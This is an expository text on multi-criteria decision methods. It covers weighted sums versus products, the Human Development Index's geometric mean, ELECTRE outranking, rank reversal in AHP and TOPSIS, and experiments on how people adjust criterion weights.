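Both stakeholders rank R second, but averaging their weights puts it last. Giving the stakeholders unequal shares in the average can change whether P or Q wins, but it can't make R win. Maximin would choose R because its lowest total is 45, compared with 10 for P and Q. Multiplying the two stakeholders' totals for each option would also favor R.

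It isn't obvious that the group should want R. If the totals are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, a coin toss between P and Q gives each stakeholder an expected 50, so both would prefer the toss to R, and a council that chose R would overrule them both. But councils seldom choose sites by tossing coins, and after the toss one stakeholder would be left with 10. The case against R is stronger if the same people face many such decisions, because the council can then favour each of them in turn.

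Tofallis describes a manager choosing an assistant from three candidates. Two are each excellent on a different criterion and terrible on the other, and no weights can select the third, who is reasonable on both. Milan Zeleny called this the linearity trap. Tofallis also repeats Andrzej Wierzbicki's account of a Polish law that made public bodies state their weights when buying goods and services. Buyers soon found they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. The account includes no figures, so it doesn't establish how often this happened.

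A balanced alternative loses under every weight only if it falls below the line that joins the extremes. If R scored 55 on both criteria, it would win for any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55. If the council judged the depot sites on cost and environment alone, B would win under some weights, because its environment score of 60 is above the 43.3 it would need.

One way to reward balance is to use a non-additive average, in which a set of criteria can weigh more than the sum of its members' weights. Suppose each of two criteria weighs 0.3 alone but the two together weigh 1. The score that an alternative reaches on both criteria counts in full, and any excess on one criterion is multiplied by 0.3. R gets 45, while P and Q get 30 each.

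### Multiplying instead of adding

A better-known method, the weighted product, raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of an alternative's scores, whereas the geometric mean discussed earlier combined different people's weights. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019), in *Step 6*, a training course from the European Commission's research service, compare the two means for a monkey choosing lunch:

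| Lunch | Safety | Taste | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but dull | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Tasty but dangerous | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The product favors balanced scores because an extra point raises it more on a criterion where the score is low. At the depot, it gives B 57.5, A 43.1 and C 40.8, the same order as the sum but with a much wider lead for B. One point of environment is now worth 3.7 points of cost at site A, where the environment score is 20, and 0.2 points of cost at site C, where it is 90.

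Tofallis recommends the weighted product partly because changing a criterion's units multiplies every total by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. This property also prevents rank reversal. The method can still select an extreme candidate if one criterion has a heavy enough weight. It also requires scales with a true zero, such as price and distance, and the depot's scores don't have one.

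A weighted product ranks alternatives exactly as an additive model would if it used the logarithms of the scores, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. A balanced alternative can therefore still fail to win under any set of weights, though this happens over a smaller range of scores. Against rivals scoring 80 and 20, and 20 and 80, it needs more than 50 on both criteria to win under some weighted sum, and more than 40 to win under some weighted product. Averaging stakeholders' weights also still amounts to averaging their satisfaction, since if they all use the same scores, the product calculated from their mean weights equals the geometric mean of their individual products.

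Similarly, an additive model can reward balance if its value functions flatten towards the top. Replacing each score by ten times its square root gives R 67 and leaves P and Q at 50 under equal weights. This transformation is reasonable if the original scores were raw measurements. If they came from asking stakeholders to judge equal steps in value, it would contradict their answers.

### The Human Development Index

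The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries by life expectancy, schooling and income in its Human Development Index since 1990. The index was the arithmetic mean of three scores, one for each dimension, until 2010, when UNDP switched to the geometric mean, which it still uses. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an index of 0.515. The arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

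UNDP wanted to stop a good result in one dimension from fully making up for a bad one in another. Within education, though, it still takes the arithmetic mean of children's expected years of schooling and adults' actual years. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol every child, and UNDP thinks the children's expected years should make up for the adults' lack of schooling.

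Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, calculated what the new formula implied about the value of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, asked how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The formula for the answer is

income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − minimum life expectancy)

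In the Human Development Index, the implied value of an extra year of life is income times the natural log of income over its minimum, divided by the years of life expectancy above the minimum. Zimbabwe's income was $176 per person and the minimum on the scale was $163, so the numerator is about $13.50. Life expectancy was about 27 years above the minimum, so a year of life was worth about 50 cents, close to Ravallion's figure of $0.51. A policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have counted as an improvement in human development. In the richest countries a year was worth about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

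The geometric mean put a low value on a year of life in Zimbabwe because the country's income score was almost zero. Under the geometric mean, a tiny rise in a score near zero offsets a large loss in another score. An arithmetic mean on the same scales would have valued a year of life at about a tenth of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. The weights were one third each under both formulas, so under the geometric mean the weights alone don't determine the trade-off between criteria.

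Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not utility or welfare, so its trade-offs should not be read as the value of a life. On this view, the huge differences mean only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. Rodríguez also defended the principle that people benefit more from an improvement where they have less.

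Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula should not have used a constant rate of substitution, but pointed out that substitution is itself a matter of trade-offs. He is right that UNDP couldn't object to the old trade-offs and then call the new ones irrelevant, because a government that uses the index to judge a policy accepts its trade-offs, whatever the index measures.

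Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean, so that an extra year of life adds the same amount to the index in every country. He also shows that if any score is zero, the geometric mean stays at zero even when other scores improve. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first score to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean unchanged, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Anand cites another of Ravallion's calculations, which found that, with income and schooling held fixed, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the Democratic Republic of Congo, the country ranked just above it.

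Ravallion prefers an index by Satya Chakravarty that raises each score to a power below one and then takes the arithmetic mean, which makes it an additive model with curved value functions. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* accepts that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that UNDP's index gives more sensible rankings. The choice between UNDP's two means hardly affects the order of countries (the rank correlation is 0.999), but it matters much more to a government that uses the index to decide between clinics and roads.

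### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods avoid rates of exchange altogether. Bernard Roy developed the best-known family of them, called ELECTRE. They compare alternatives two at a time, much as majority voting does, with the criteria as voters. Bouyssou and colleagues explain the simplest version, ELECTRE I, in which one alternative outranks another if it passes two tests:

1. The criteria on which it is at least as good have a combined weight, called the concordance index, that reaches a chosen threshold.
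2. On no criterion is it so far behind that the analyst has declared a veto.

A is at least as good as B on cost and safety, so with the depot's mean weights its index against B is 0.400 + 0.233 = 0.633. B's index against A is 0.600, because the two tie on safety and the safety weight counts toward both indices. A and B each have an index of 0.633 against C, and C has 0.367 against either of them.

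Suppose the threshold is 0.62 and a 50-point deficit on any criterion triggers a veto. A outranks B, and B outranks C, but A doesn't outrank C because C is 70 points ahead on environment. ELECTRE I then selects the kernel, a shortlist in which no member outranks another and at least one member outranks each excluded option. The kernel is A and C. It excludes B, which wins under the additive model, and includes C, although B outranks C. If a 40-point deficit triggers a veto, A no longer outranks B, and the kernel becomes A and B.

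A veto can cancel a preference but can't create one in the other direction, so outranking methods may keep a balanced alternative on the shortlist without choosing it. With equal weights and a threshold above 0.5, none of P, Q and R outranks another, and the council has to choose among all three. This answer is less definite than a weighted sum's, but supporters of outranking methods see it as honest, since people often can't say which of two very different alternatives they prefer.

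Weights have a different meaning in outranking methods. In ELECTRE I, an option with any lead on a criterion earns that criterion's whole weight, whereas in the additive model a small lead adds little to the total even if the criterion is heavily weighted. A weight in ELECTRE I therefore works like a number of votes and doesn't depend on the criterion's scale.

The student buying a sports car shows why weights for a weighted sum shouldn't be used as votes. He gave 0.4 to acceleration, 0.2 each to cost and response in fifth gear, and 0.1 each to brakes and road-holding. Used as votes, these weights would let acceleration and response in fifth gear outvote the other three criteria, although he thought a fast car was useless if it couldn't brake. When Bouyssou and colleagues converted the weights to another way of scaling the measurements, the joint weight of acceleration and fifth-gear response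 fell from 0.60 to 0.27. They therefore chose new weights for ELECTRE, from 0.27 for cost down to 0.17 for brakes. With a threshold of 0.60, thirteen of the fourteen cars were in cycles. At 0.65 the cycles vanished and three cars made the shortlist, including the Peugeot he had chosen.

The same mistake is possible at the depot. If the analyst doubles the length of the cost scale and adjusts the mean weights correctly, the weight on cost rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The additive ranking doesn't change, but in ELECTRE cost would outweigh safety and environment combined, although no stakeholder's preferences had changed.

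Averaging outranking weights therefore differs from averaging swing weights. With outranking weights, each stakeholder splits one vote among the criteria, and the average pools the votes. If the depot's weights were votes, the stakeholders' own indexes for A against B would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the group's index would be their mean, 0.633. If every stakeholder's index reaches the threshold, the group's does too. The average does not add up satisfaction, and the 30 points by which stakeholder 3 prefers B do not affect it. Averaging votes doesn't require judging that one person's gain is larger than another's, but it does require deciding how many votes each person should have.

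### Minimum requirements and the case for full compensation

Rejecting alternatives before the calculation if they have very poor scores also favours balance. Requiring a score of at least 30 on each criterion would eliminate P and Q and leave R. Dias and colleagues recommend such limits, citing Giuseppe Munda's worry that a very good result on one criterion may hide a very bad one on another.

The result can depend heavily on the minimum chosen. At the depot, a minimum of 20 on every criterion rejects nothing, while a minimum of 21 leaves only B. The student first rejected cars with poor brakes or road-holding, then those that took 30 seconds or more to cover a kilometre from rest. He set these limits after looking at all the cars. The limits eliminated a Renault that took exactly 30 seconds, although it had the best road-holding of the fourteen and later appeared on the ELECTRE shortlist.

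Minimums can also give every stakeholder a veto. If stakeholder 1 insists on a score of at least 30 for cost and stakeholder 3 on at least 70 for environment, no depot site qualifies.

The best defence of full compensation is that people can inspect its trade-offs. Anyone who knows the depot's mean weights can work out that a point of environment is worth £183,000 and argue that this is too little. A minimum score also implies a trade-off rate, but an unlimited one. A council that rejects a site for scoring 20 on environment, but would accept it at 21, treats that single point as worth more than any possible saving. It may then value the next point at £183,000, and few people who saw the two values together would defend both.

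A council that cares most about avoiding the worst damage can instead make the value function steep at the bottom, so that saving the last few hectares of wetland earns most of the points. The trade-off rate there is high but finite, and stakeholders can still argue about it. But this approach assumes that stakeholders can say what they would give up, and some can't or won't. It also doesn't apply where the law forbids a level of danger, because a site that breaks the law isn't one of the council's alternatives, however cheap it is.

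## Rank reversal in proofs and simulations

The list of alternatives can change during a decision, for example when a landowner withdraws a site or somebody proposes a new one. Two alternatives that stay on the list then sometimes change places in the ranking, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Analysts call this rank reversal and have argued about it since 1983, mostly in connection with the AHP, but it can also happen in the additive model.

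### A losing site that decides the winner

Suppose the council starts with only sites A and B, and the analyst uses local scales. A is cheaper, so it scores 100 for cost and B scores 0. B scores 100 for environment and A scores 0. They tie on safety, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With the mean weights, A wins by 40.0 points to 36.7.

Now site C joins the list. C is the most expensive site, so it scores 0 for cost and B's score rises from 0 to 66.7. C is also the least safe, so A and B both score 100 for safety. C is the best site on environment, so it scores 100 and B falls from 100 to 57.1. The totals are now 71.0 for B, 63.3 for A and 36.7 for C. The council therefore builds at B, but it would build at A if C, which came last, were removed from the list.

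The ranking reverses because adding C changes what 100 points represent. It triples the range of the cost scale, from £4 million to £12 million, but widens the environment scale by only three quarters. The analyst should therefore have raised the weight on cost relative to the weight on environment, but left both unchanged.

A fixed scale avoids the problem, because adding C doesn't change the scores of A and B. The analyst can also keep the local scales and multiply each weight by the range its scale covers, measured in points of the fixed scale. Without C, the ranges are 20 for cost and 40 for environment, and with C they are 60, 10 and 70 for the three criteria.

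| Sites listed and weights used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, mean weights unchanged | 40.0 | 36.7 | |
| A, B and C, mean weights unchanged | 63.3 | 71.0 | 36.7 |
| A and B, weights multiplied by ranges | 8.0 | 14.7 | |
| A, B and C, weights multiplied by ranges | 26.3 | 33.0 | 25.7 |

With the adjusted weights, B leads A by 6.7 points with or without C, as it did on the fixed scales. To see why the method works, write Rⱼ for the range on criterion *j*. The local scale divides every difference in score by Rⱼ, and the new weight multiplies it by Rⱼ:

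(wⱼ × Rⱼ) × (sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A)) / Rⱼ = wⱼ × (sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A))

The range cancels on every criterion, so C drops out. The additive model can therefore reverse two alternatives only when the scales change and the weights don't change in proportion. Calculating the corrected weights is safer than asking the stakeholders for new ones, because experiments have found that people adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

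### Reversal through the stakeholders' shares

Averaging can also reverse a ranking, even when every stakeholder adjusts their weights perfectly. Suppose two people weight two criteria on fixed scales. Person 1 uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and person 2 uses 0.2 and 0.8. Site X scores 60 and 40, and site Y scores 40 and 62. With the mean weights, Y beats X by 51 points to 50.

Suppose the analyst uses local scales instead, and each person gives exactly the swing weights their preferences imply. Then somebody proposes site Z, which scores 40 and 0.

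| | X and Y listed | X, Y and Z listed |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's weights | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Person 2's weights | 0.19, 0.81 | 0.07, 0.93 |
| Mean weights | 0.485, 0.515 | 0.319, 0.681 |
| X's total | 48.5 | 75.8 |
| Y's total | 51.5 | 68.1 |

Z is no better than X or Y on either criterion, yet adding it makes X win. The reversal comes from rescaling each person's weights to sum to 1 on the new scales, not from a mistake by either person. Z widens the second scale, which matters most to person 2, from 22 points to 62. Each point on it now counts for less in person 2's total, and person 2's effective share falls from 49% to 35%.

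To avoid this, the analyst should average the weights once, on fixed scales, and then multiply the mean weights by any new ranges. At the depot, B happens to stay ahead of A either way.

### Belton and Gear's copy

The original AHP has no fixed scale. The analyst divides the scores on each criterion by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of an existing alternative can reverse a ranking.

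Their example has three equally important criteria and three alternatives, here called J, K and L. K is nine times as good as each of the others on the first criterion, and J is nine times as good as each of the others on the second. On the third, J, K and L score in the ratio 8:9:1. K ranks first. They then add M, which is identical to K.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
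| J, before M | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.451 |
| K, before M | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.470 |
| J, after M | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.365 |
| K, after M | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.289 |

J now ranks above both K and K's copy, although nobody has changed their judgement of J against K. M is excellent on the first criterion, so K has to share that criterion's points with it. M is poor on the second, so J loses little there.

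This is the depot problem again, except that each score is now a share of the criterion's total across the listed alternatives. Adding M raises that total by 82% on the first criterion, 9% on the second and 50% on the third. If the analyst multiplies the three weights by 1.82, 1.09 and 1.50, K leads J by the same 4% as before.

An added alternative can change the ranking without being a copy of an existing one. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two alternatives that tie at 0.5, because each is three times as good as the other on one of two equally weighted criteria. Adding a third alternative, which is no better than the second on either criterion, puts the first ahead of the second by 0.383 to 0.350.

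Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the best score on each criterion instead of by the sum. In their example, M would then change nothing, since it only equals the best. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, objected that this method can also reverse rankings, which happens when a new alternative beats the existing best score on a criterion. In Schoner's example, if a new alternative is twice as good as the second alternative on the first criterion and a third as good on the other, dividing by the best scores breaks the tie and puts the first alternative ahead by 0.58 to 0.42. Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that they had meant the criterion weights to change accordingly, and with that addition their method is sound. Saaty later adopted division by the best score as an option, called the ideal mode. The 1984 objection applies to it too, unless the analyst keeps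 dividing by the original best.

Schoner uses a game to explain why the weights have to change. In the game, a computer stores the true value of some houses. House A's location is worth 20, its size 5 and its condition 5. House B's are worth 4, 10 and 1, and house C's 20, 2 and 8. A and C are therefore worth 30 each and B is worth 15. The computer can't answer whether location matters more than size unless the question specifies which houses it refers to, because location is worth four times as much as size in house A but less than half as much in house B.

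One of Schoner's remedies is to ask how much each criterion contributes in total across the listed options. With A and B listed, location contributes 24, size 15 and condition 6, and weights in those proportions make A worth twice B. Adding C changes the totals to 44, 17 and 14, and weights based on these totals again give the right answer. If the analyst keeps the old weights, A scores 0.39 and C scores 0.36, although the two are worth the same.

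Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, give an example where the error also keeps the best alternative from ranking first. A new alternative should win with 0.406, but with unadjusted weights it comes second, and the two older alternatives swap places. Wedley and Wijnmalen trace a related error, which Finan and Hurley discovered, to the same source. In the example, a main criterion has three sub-criteria, and the alternatives tie on one of them. If the analyst removes the tied sub-criterion and divides the main criterion's whole weight between the other two, their weights rise from 0.11 each to 0.275 each, and the second alternative goes from leading 0.523 to 0.477 to trailing 0.49 to 0.51.

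Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this can't happen without sub-criteria, because rescaling all the remaining weights by one factor multiplies every difference between totals by that factor. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) too broadly list the removal of such a criterion as a hazard of additive models in general.

### Saaty's defence

Saaty thought that some rank reversals were correct, and that a method unable to produce them was missing something real. He collects the best examples in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*.

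In one example, borrowed from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak because a bad cook could ruin the steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but takes them as a sign of a good kitchen and orders steak.

In another, a woman likes two hats equally. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one, the woman buys the other, because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat.

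The third example comes from Forman. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, which the company badly needs, so the company prefers Jack. Then it hires John, who can also use computers, though less well than Jack. Now the company prefers Susan to Jack.

All three changes of mind are reasonable. Schoner accepts the restaurant case and tells such cases apart by asking whether the old order would come back if the new alternative disappeared. If the kitchen ran out of frogs' legs, the diner would still want steak, because the information about the cook remains. In the depot example, A wins again once C is removed, so C gave no information.

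The hat example fails to support the AHP for a different reason. In Saaty's calculation, the two hats are equally rare at first, but after the copy appears, the single hat is judged six times as rare as the other. A change that large in a judgement would change the ranking under any method. Schoner adds that scarcity should be a criterion if it matters, and gives an example where it doesn't. Someone who prefers tennis to golf thinks of hiking and rates it the same as tennis for enjoyment and exercise. The AHP may now rank golf first, so this person would spend the summer on golf despite preferring both tennis and hiking.

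The example of Jack and Susan is harder to dismiss. Neither of them has changed, but the company's need for another person who can use computers has. Saaty argues that the AHP adjusts for this by itself, while other methods leave it to discussion. But the AHP responds to the number of names on the list, so it would make the same adjustment if John had only applied for a job, even though the company's need depends on whom it has hired.

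Saaty also cites a sales trick in which shoppers who think a $300 product too expensive beside one at $150 often choose it once a similar product at $1,000 appears. Schoner replies that such findings describe how people err, and that psychologists publish them as warnings. Saaty's own AHP example also shows the opposite effect. The better and more expensive of two products leads by 0.542 to 0.458, but when he adds a third product of the same quality at a still higher price, the cheapest product wins by 0.379 to 0.338.

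Saaty's practical rule was that people with standards should rate each alternative against them, which preserves the order, while people without standards should compare the alternatives directly and accept reversals. Schoner objects, using the example of a university admissions committee. Tuesday's applications can change Monday's ranking if the committee compares applicants with one another, but not if it rates them against standards. An applicant's place may therefore depend on which permitted technique the committee picked.

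*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle view that reversal is undesirable but doesn't by itself invalidate the method, and that analysts need to work out where the method is suitable. Judging by the examples above, it is poorly suited to choosing among separate sites for one depot, because the council will build only one and adding C to the list makes neither A nor B scarcer.

### A rule that can't reverse

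Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, argue that no way of normalising scores over the list can rescue the weighted sum, because every such method adjusts each score by the size of the others. They recommend the weighted product, under which the ratio of two alternatives' totals is

total(J) / total(K) = (s₁(J)/s₁(K))^w₁ × (s₂(J)/s₂(K))^w₂ × …

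The comparison depends only on the ratios between J's and K's scores. Normalising divides both scores on a criterion by the same number, which cancels, so a third alternative cannot affect their ratio. In Belton and Gear's example, the ratio of J's overall score to K's is the cube root of 1/9 × 9 × 8/9, or 0.96, so K ranks above J whether or not K's copy is included.

The proof holds for any weights, as long as they stay the same. It needs scores whose ratios are meaningful, and the ratios of the depot's scores are not. The result about normalising does not apply to fixed scales, because a fixed scale does not depend on the list.

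### How often it happens

In *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella simulated the AHP 100,000 times with four alternatives and five criteria. In each run they drew every alternative's strength on each criterion at random from the whole numbers 1 to 9, normalised the scores to sum to 1 and added them up with random criterion weights. Then they deleted the last alternative, normalised again, kept the same weights and checked whether the other three kept their order.

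The frequency of reversal depended on how evenly the weights were spread, as measured by their entropy, −Σ vⱼ ln vⱼ, where vⱼ is the weight on criterion *j*. Entropy is 0 when one criterion has all the weight, and reversal is then impossible. It is highest when all the weights are equal, and in that case reversal occurred in about 23% of runs.

In a further study of 5,000 random cases, they replaced the weighted sum with a family of averages ranging from the weighted product to the weighted sum. The weighted product produced no reversals, and reversals became steadily more common as the average moved toward the weighted sum.

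The 23% includes any change in the order of the three remaining alternatives, even a swap between second and third, so the winner must have changed less often. Random scores also differ from those on a real shortlist, from which somebody has usually removed the plainly bad alternatives. Saaty thought reversals were infrequent, but no count from real decisions shows whether he was right.

Fedrizzi and colleagues then simulated groups and found reversals about half as frequent with five members as with one person. They conjecture that larger groups have fewer still. The simulation doesn't show that averaging weights reduces reversals, because the members differed only in their comparisons of the alternatives. Those comparisons were combined by geometric mean, and a single set of criterion weights was applied to the result. Since the comparisons were random, averaging them probably evened out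 the extremes that make the scales shift.

For stakeholders who agree on scores but differ in weights, the single-person results are the better guide, and they suggest the opposite. The entropy of the mean weights is never below the average entropy of the members' weights. At the depot, the three stakeholders' weights have entropies of 0.90, 1.03 and 0.64, while the mean weights have an entropy of 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10. Averaging therefore moves a group towards the even weights at which simulated reversals were most common. Nobody appears to have simulated this case directly.

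Research has concentrated on the AHP. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reviewed 130 journal articles published from 1980 to 2015. Of these, 99 dealt with the AHP and only three with TOPSIS, another popular method. They sorted the reversals into five types. In the first three, the ranking may change when the analyst adds or removes an alternative, replaces a losing alternative with a worse one, or drops a criterion on which all the alternatives tie. In the other two, the rankings contradict one another, for instance when an analyst splits a problem into smaller ones. Most tests covered only the first type, and the number of articles on a method reflects its popularity more than its faults.

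Mazurek and Calvo have since described a kind of reversal that occurs even when the list doesn't change. Astronauts compared 20 features for NASA's planned Gateway station in pairs, marking only which was more important, and NASA's manual assigned each preference a ratio of 2. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and tried other ratios. With a ratio of 2, the eigenvector method ranks trash removal above a table. With 4 or more, it ranks the table higher, although the astronauts' preferences are the same. Using the geometric mean of each row instead ties the two features at every ratio. They also prove that, under this method, strengthening all the preferences equally never changes the order.

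### Distance from an ideal

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks alternatives by their distances from an imaginary ideal and an imaginary worst case. The analyst normalises the scores and multiplies them by the weights, then builds the ideal from the best weighted score on each criterion and the worst case from the lowest. An alternative's closeness is its distance from the worst case divided by the sum of its distances from both. Adding an alternative can change the ideal and the worst case, because both are built from the scores of the alternatives being compared.

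Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, worked out when adding an alternative changes the order of two existing ones. They consider a new alternative that raises the best score on one criterion. The order holds if the leader scores no higher than its rival on that criterion. If the leader scores higher, it may lose its lead, mainly when the two are nearly level. In their example of four fighter aircraft, the third has a closeness of 0.380 and the fourth 0.378. If a fifth aircraft beats the old best on the second criterion by 20%, the fourth overtakes the third, by 0.310 to 0.307.

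Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, sort the many proposed repairs into changes to the normalisation, the ideal points, the distance formula, the closeness formula and the procedure as a whole, and find that most change the normalisation or the ideal points. Shih and colleagues conclude that fixing the ideal and the worst case in advance is necessary and sufficient to prevent rank reversal. They fix them by adding an imaginary alternative with extreme scores and leaving it out of the final ranking. This amounts to using a fixed scale, and it works as long as no new alternative scores beyond those extremes.

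Changing only the distance formula doesn't eliminate rank reversal in TOPSIS. Ciardiello and Genovese (2023), in *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*, suggest that reversals may be less common with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps on each criterion. In one random case with 25 alternatives, adding a 26th caused no reversals. A similar test with the Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest gap, produced many.

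Ranking by closeness in the Manhattan version of TOPSIS gives the same order as adding up the alternatives' normalised, weighted scores. This is because, on each criterion, an alternative's gap to the best score and its gap to the worst add up to the whole range, so the two distances have the same sum for every alternative. Adding one alternative to 25 scattered at random barely changes the normalisation scales, but adding one to a list of three sites can change them a great deal.

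The same reasoning settles a disagreement about simple additive weighting (SAW), the plain weighted sum. Ciardiello and Genovese state that TOPSIS suffers from reversals and SAW does not. Shih and colleagues mention a study that used SAW to repair other methods' rankings in the belief that it was immune. Yet *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) reports reversals in SAW, and Mazurek and Calvo attribute such reversals to normalisation over the whole list. Ciardiello and Genovese normalised the scores for TOPSIS but not for SAW, where all scores were drawn from a range of 0 to 1. SAW is immune on a fixed scale like this, but their conclusion does not apply when an analyst scores three sites relative to the worst and best among them.

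Fixing the reference points removes reversal from both methods, but the methods differ in how much the choice of points matters. Shih and colleagues warn that results may depend heavily on this choice in SPOTIS, a related method in which users set the ideal and worst points themselves. In the additive model, the choice doesn't affect the ranking, provided the weights change with it. A ranking based on distances can change, because moving the ideal further away changes each alternative's distance by a different amount, and adjusting the weights doesn't generally undo that.

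## Experiments on how people give weights

Fixing the scales stops a new site from reordering the old ones, but the stakeholders' weights must still refer to those scales, not to importance in general. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether people's weights do so by asking for weights, changing the range of one scale, and asking again.

### Whether weights follow the scale

If the range of a scale doubles, the weight on that criterion should double relative to the others. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how closely people follow this rule with a range sensitivity index. It uses the ratio of a criterion's weight to the sum of all the other weights:

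index = (new ratio − old ratio) / (correct ratio − old ratio)

The index is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. Stakeholder 2 at the depot gives cost a weight of 0.5, so the ratio is 1. If the analyst stretches the cost scale from £20 million to £40 million, the ratio should rise to 2 and the weight to 0.67. A stakeholder who raises the weight only to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5 and an index of 0.5. That is too low to keep A ahead of B in stakeholder 2's ranking. A stays ahead only if the index is above 0.6.

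People may not adjust their weights to the ranges of the criteria even when told to. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked 24 psychology students to weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a natural gas plant, and told them to take the ranges into account. The researchers then changed one range in each problem, for example by cutting the break-ins at the worst flat from 20 a year to 15, and asked for the weights again. Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 new sets of weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five stayed the same, and only one of the 40 was correct.

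The correct changes to the weights were small in this experiment, usually under 20%, so ordinary variation in the answers could have hidden some adjustment by the students. Because the changes were small, the mistakes also did little harm, and the students' new weights led to a different best alternative from the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore tried a much simpler problem with 69 other students. Three cars differed in fuel economy, from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, and in how heavy they were. The students were told that someone considered fuel economy twice as important as heaviness, given that range. Then an invention doubled every car's fuel economy, so the range became 20 to 60, which should raise the ratio of the weights from 2 to 4. When the researchers asked 34 of the students what the weights should be now, 24 said that nothing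 should change and five gave the correct answer. The researchers told the other 35 that the weights should change and asked in which direction. Of the 21 whose answers they could analyse, 14 chose the wrong direction.

Later researchers found more adjustment, but it depended on the question. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists the indexes, which are set out here with the question that each method would put to a depot stakeholder:

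| Method | Question | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important is cost compared with environment? | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | How much does going from £50 million to £30 million matter, compared with going from the worst to the best on environment? | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | How far would the cost have to fall from £50 million to matter as much as going from the worst to the best on environment? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

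People adjust their weights to the range of each criterion better when the question makes them compare changes more directly, but no method reaches an index of 1, which would mean full adjustment. For von Nitzsch and Weber's participants, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. They adjusted less when they stated ratios directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

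Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), in which the range affected the weights only once. In that experiment, the researchers had invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so participants could interpret the scales only by looking at the listed candidates. This fits Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's explanation that people who call something important already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change that range when a few alternatives change.

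*Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes a similar problem with scores. People offer to pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, perhaps because they judge by feeling, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of birds. A stakeholder who weights a scale by how bad pollution feels could easily give ten hectares of damage the same weight as a hundred.

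Some of the missing adjustment may reflect real preferences. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2020) varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products in a laboratory. People were willing to pay about 17% more when the price range was wider, apparently because each dollar mattered less to them. Such people should raise the weight on price by proportionally less than the range grows. But if a doubled range had this effect, the index would still be about 0.7, well above most measured values.

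### Monat's three cars

A low index is most harmful when the alternatives barely differ on a heavily weighted criterion. In Monat's example, scores run from 0 to 10, and a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance | 8 | 5 | 5 |
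| Style | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total on local scales | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total on fixed scales | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

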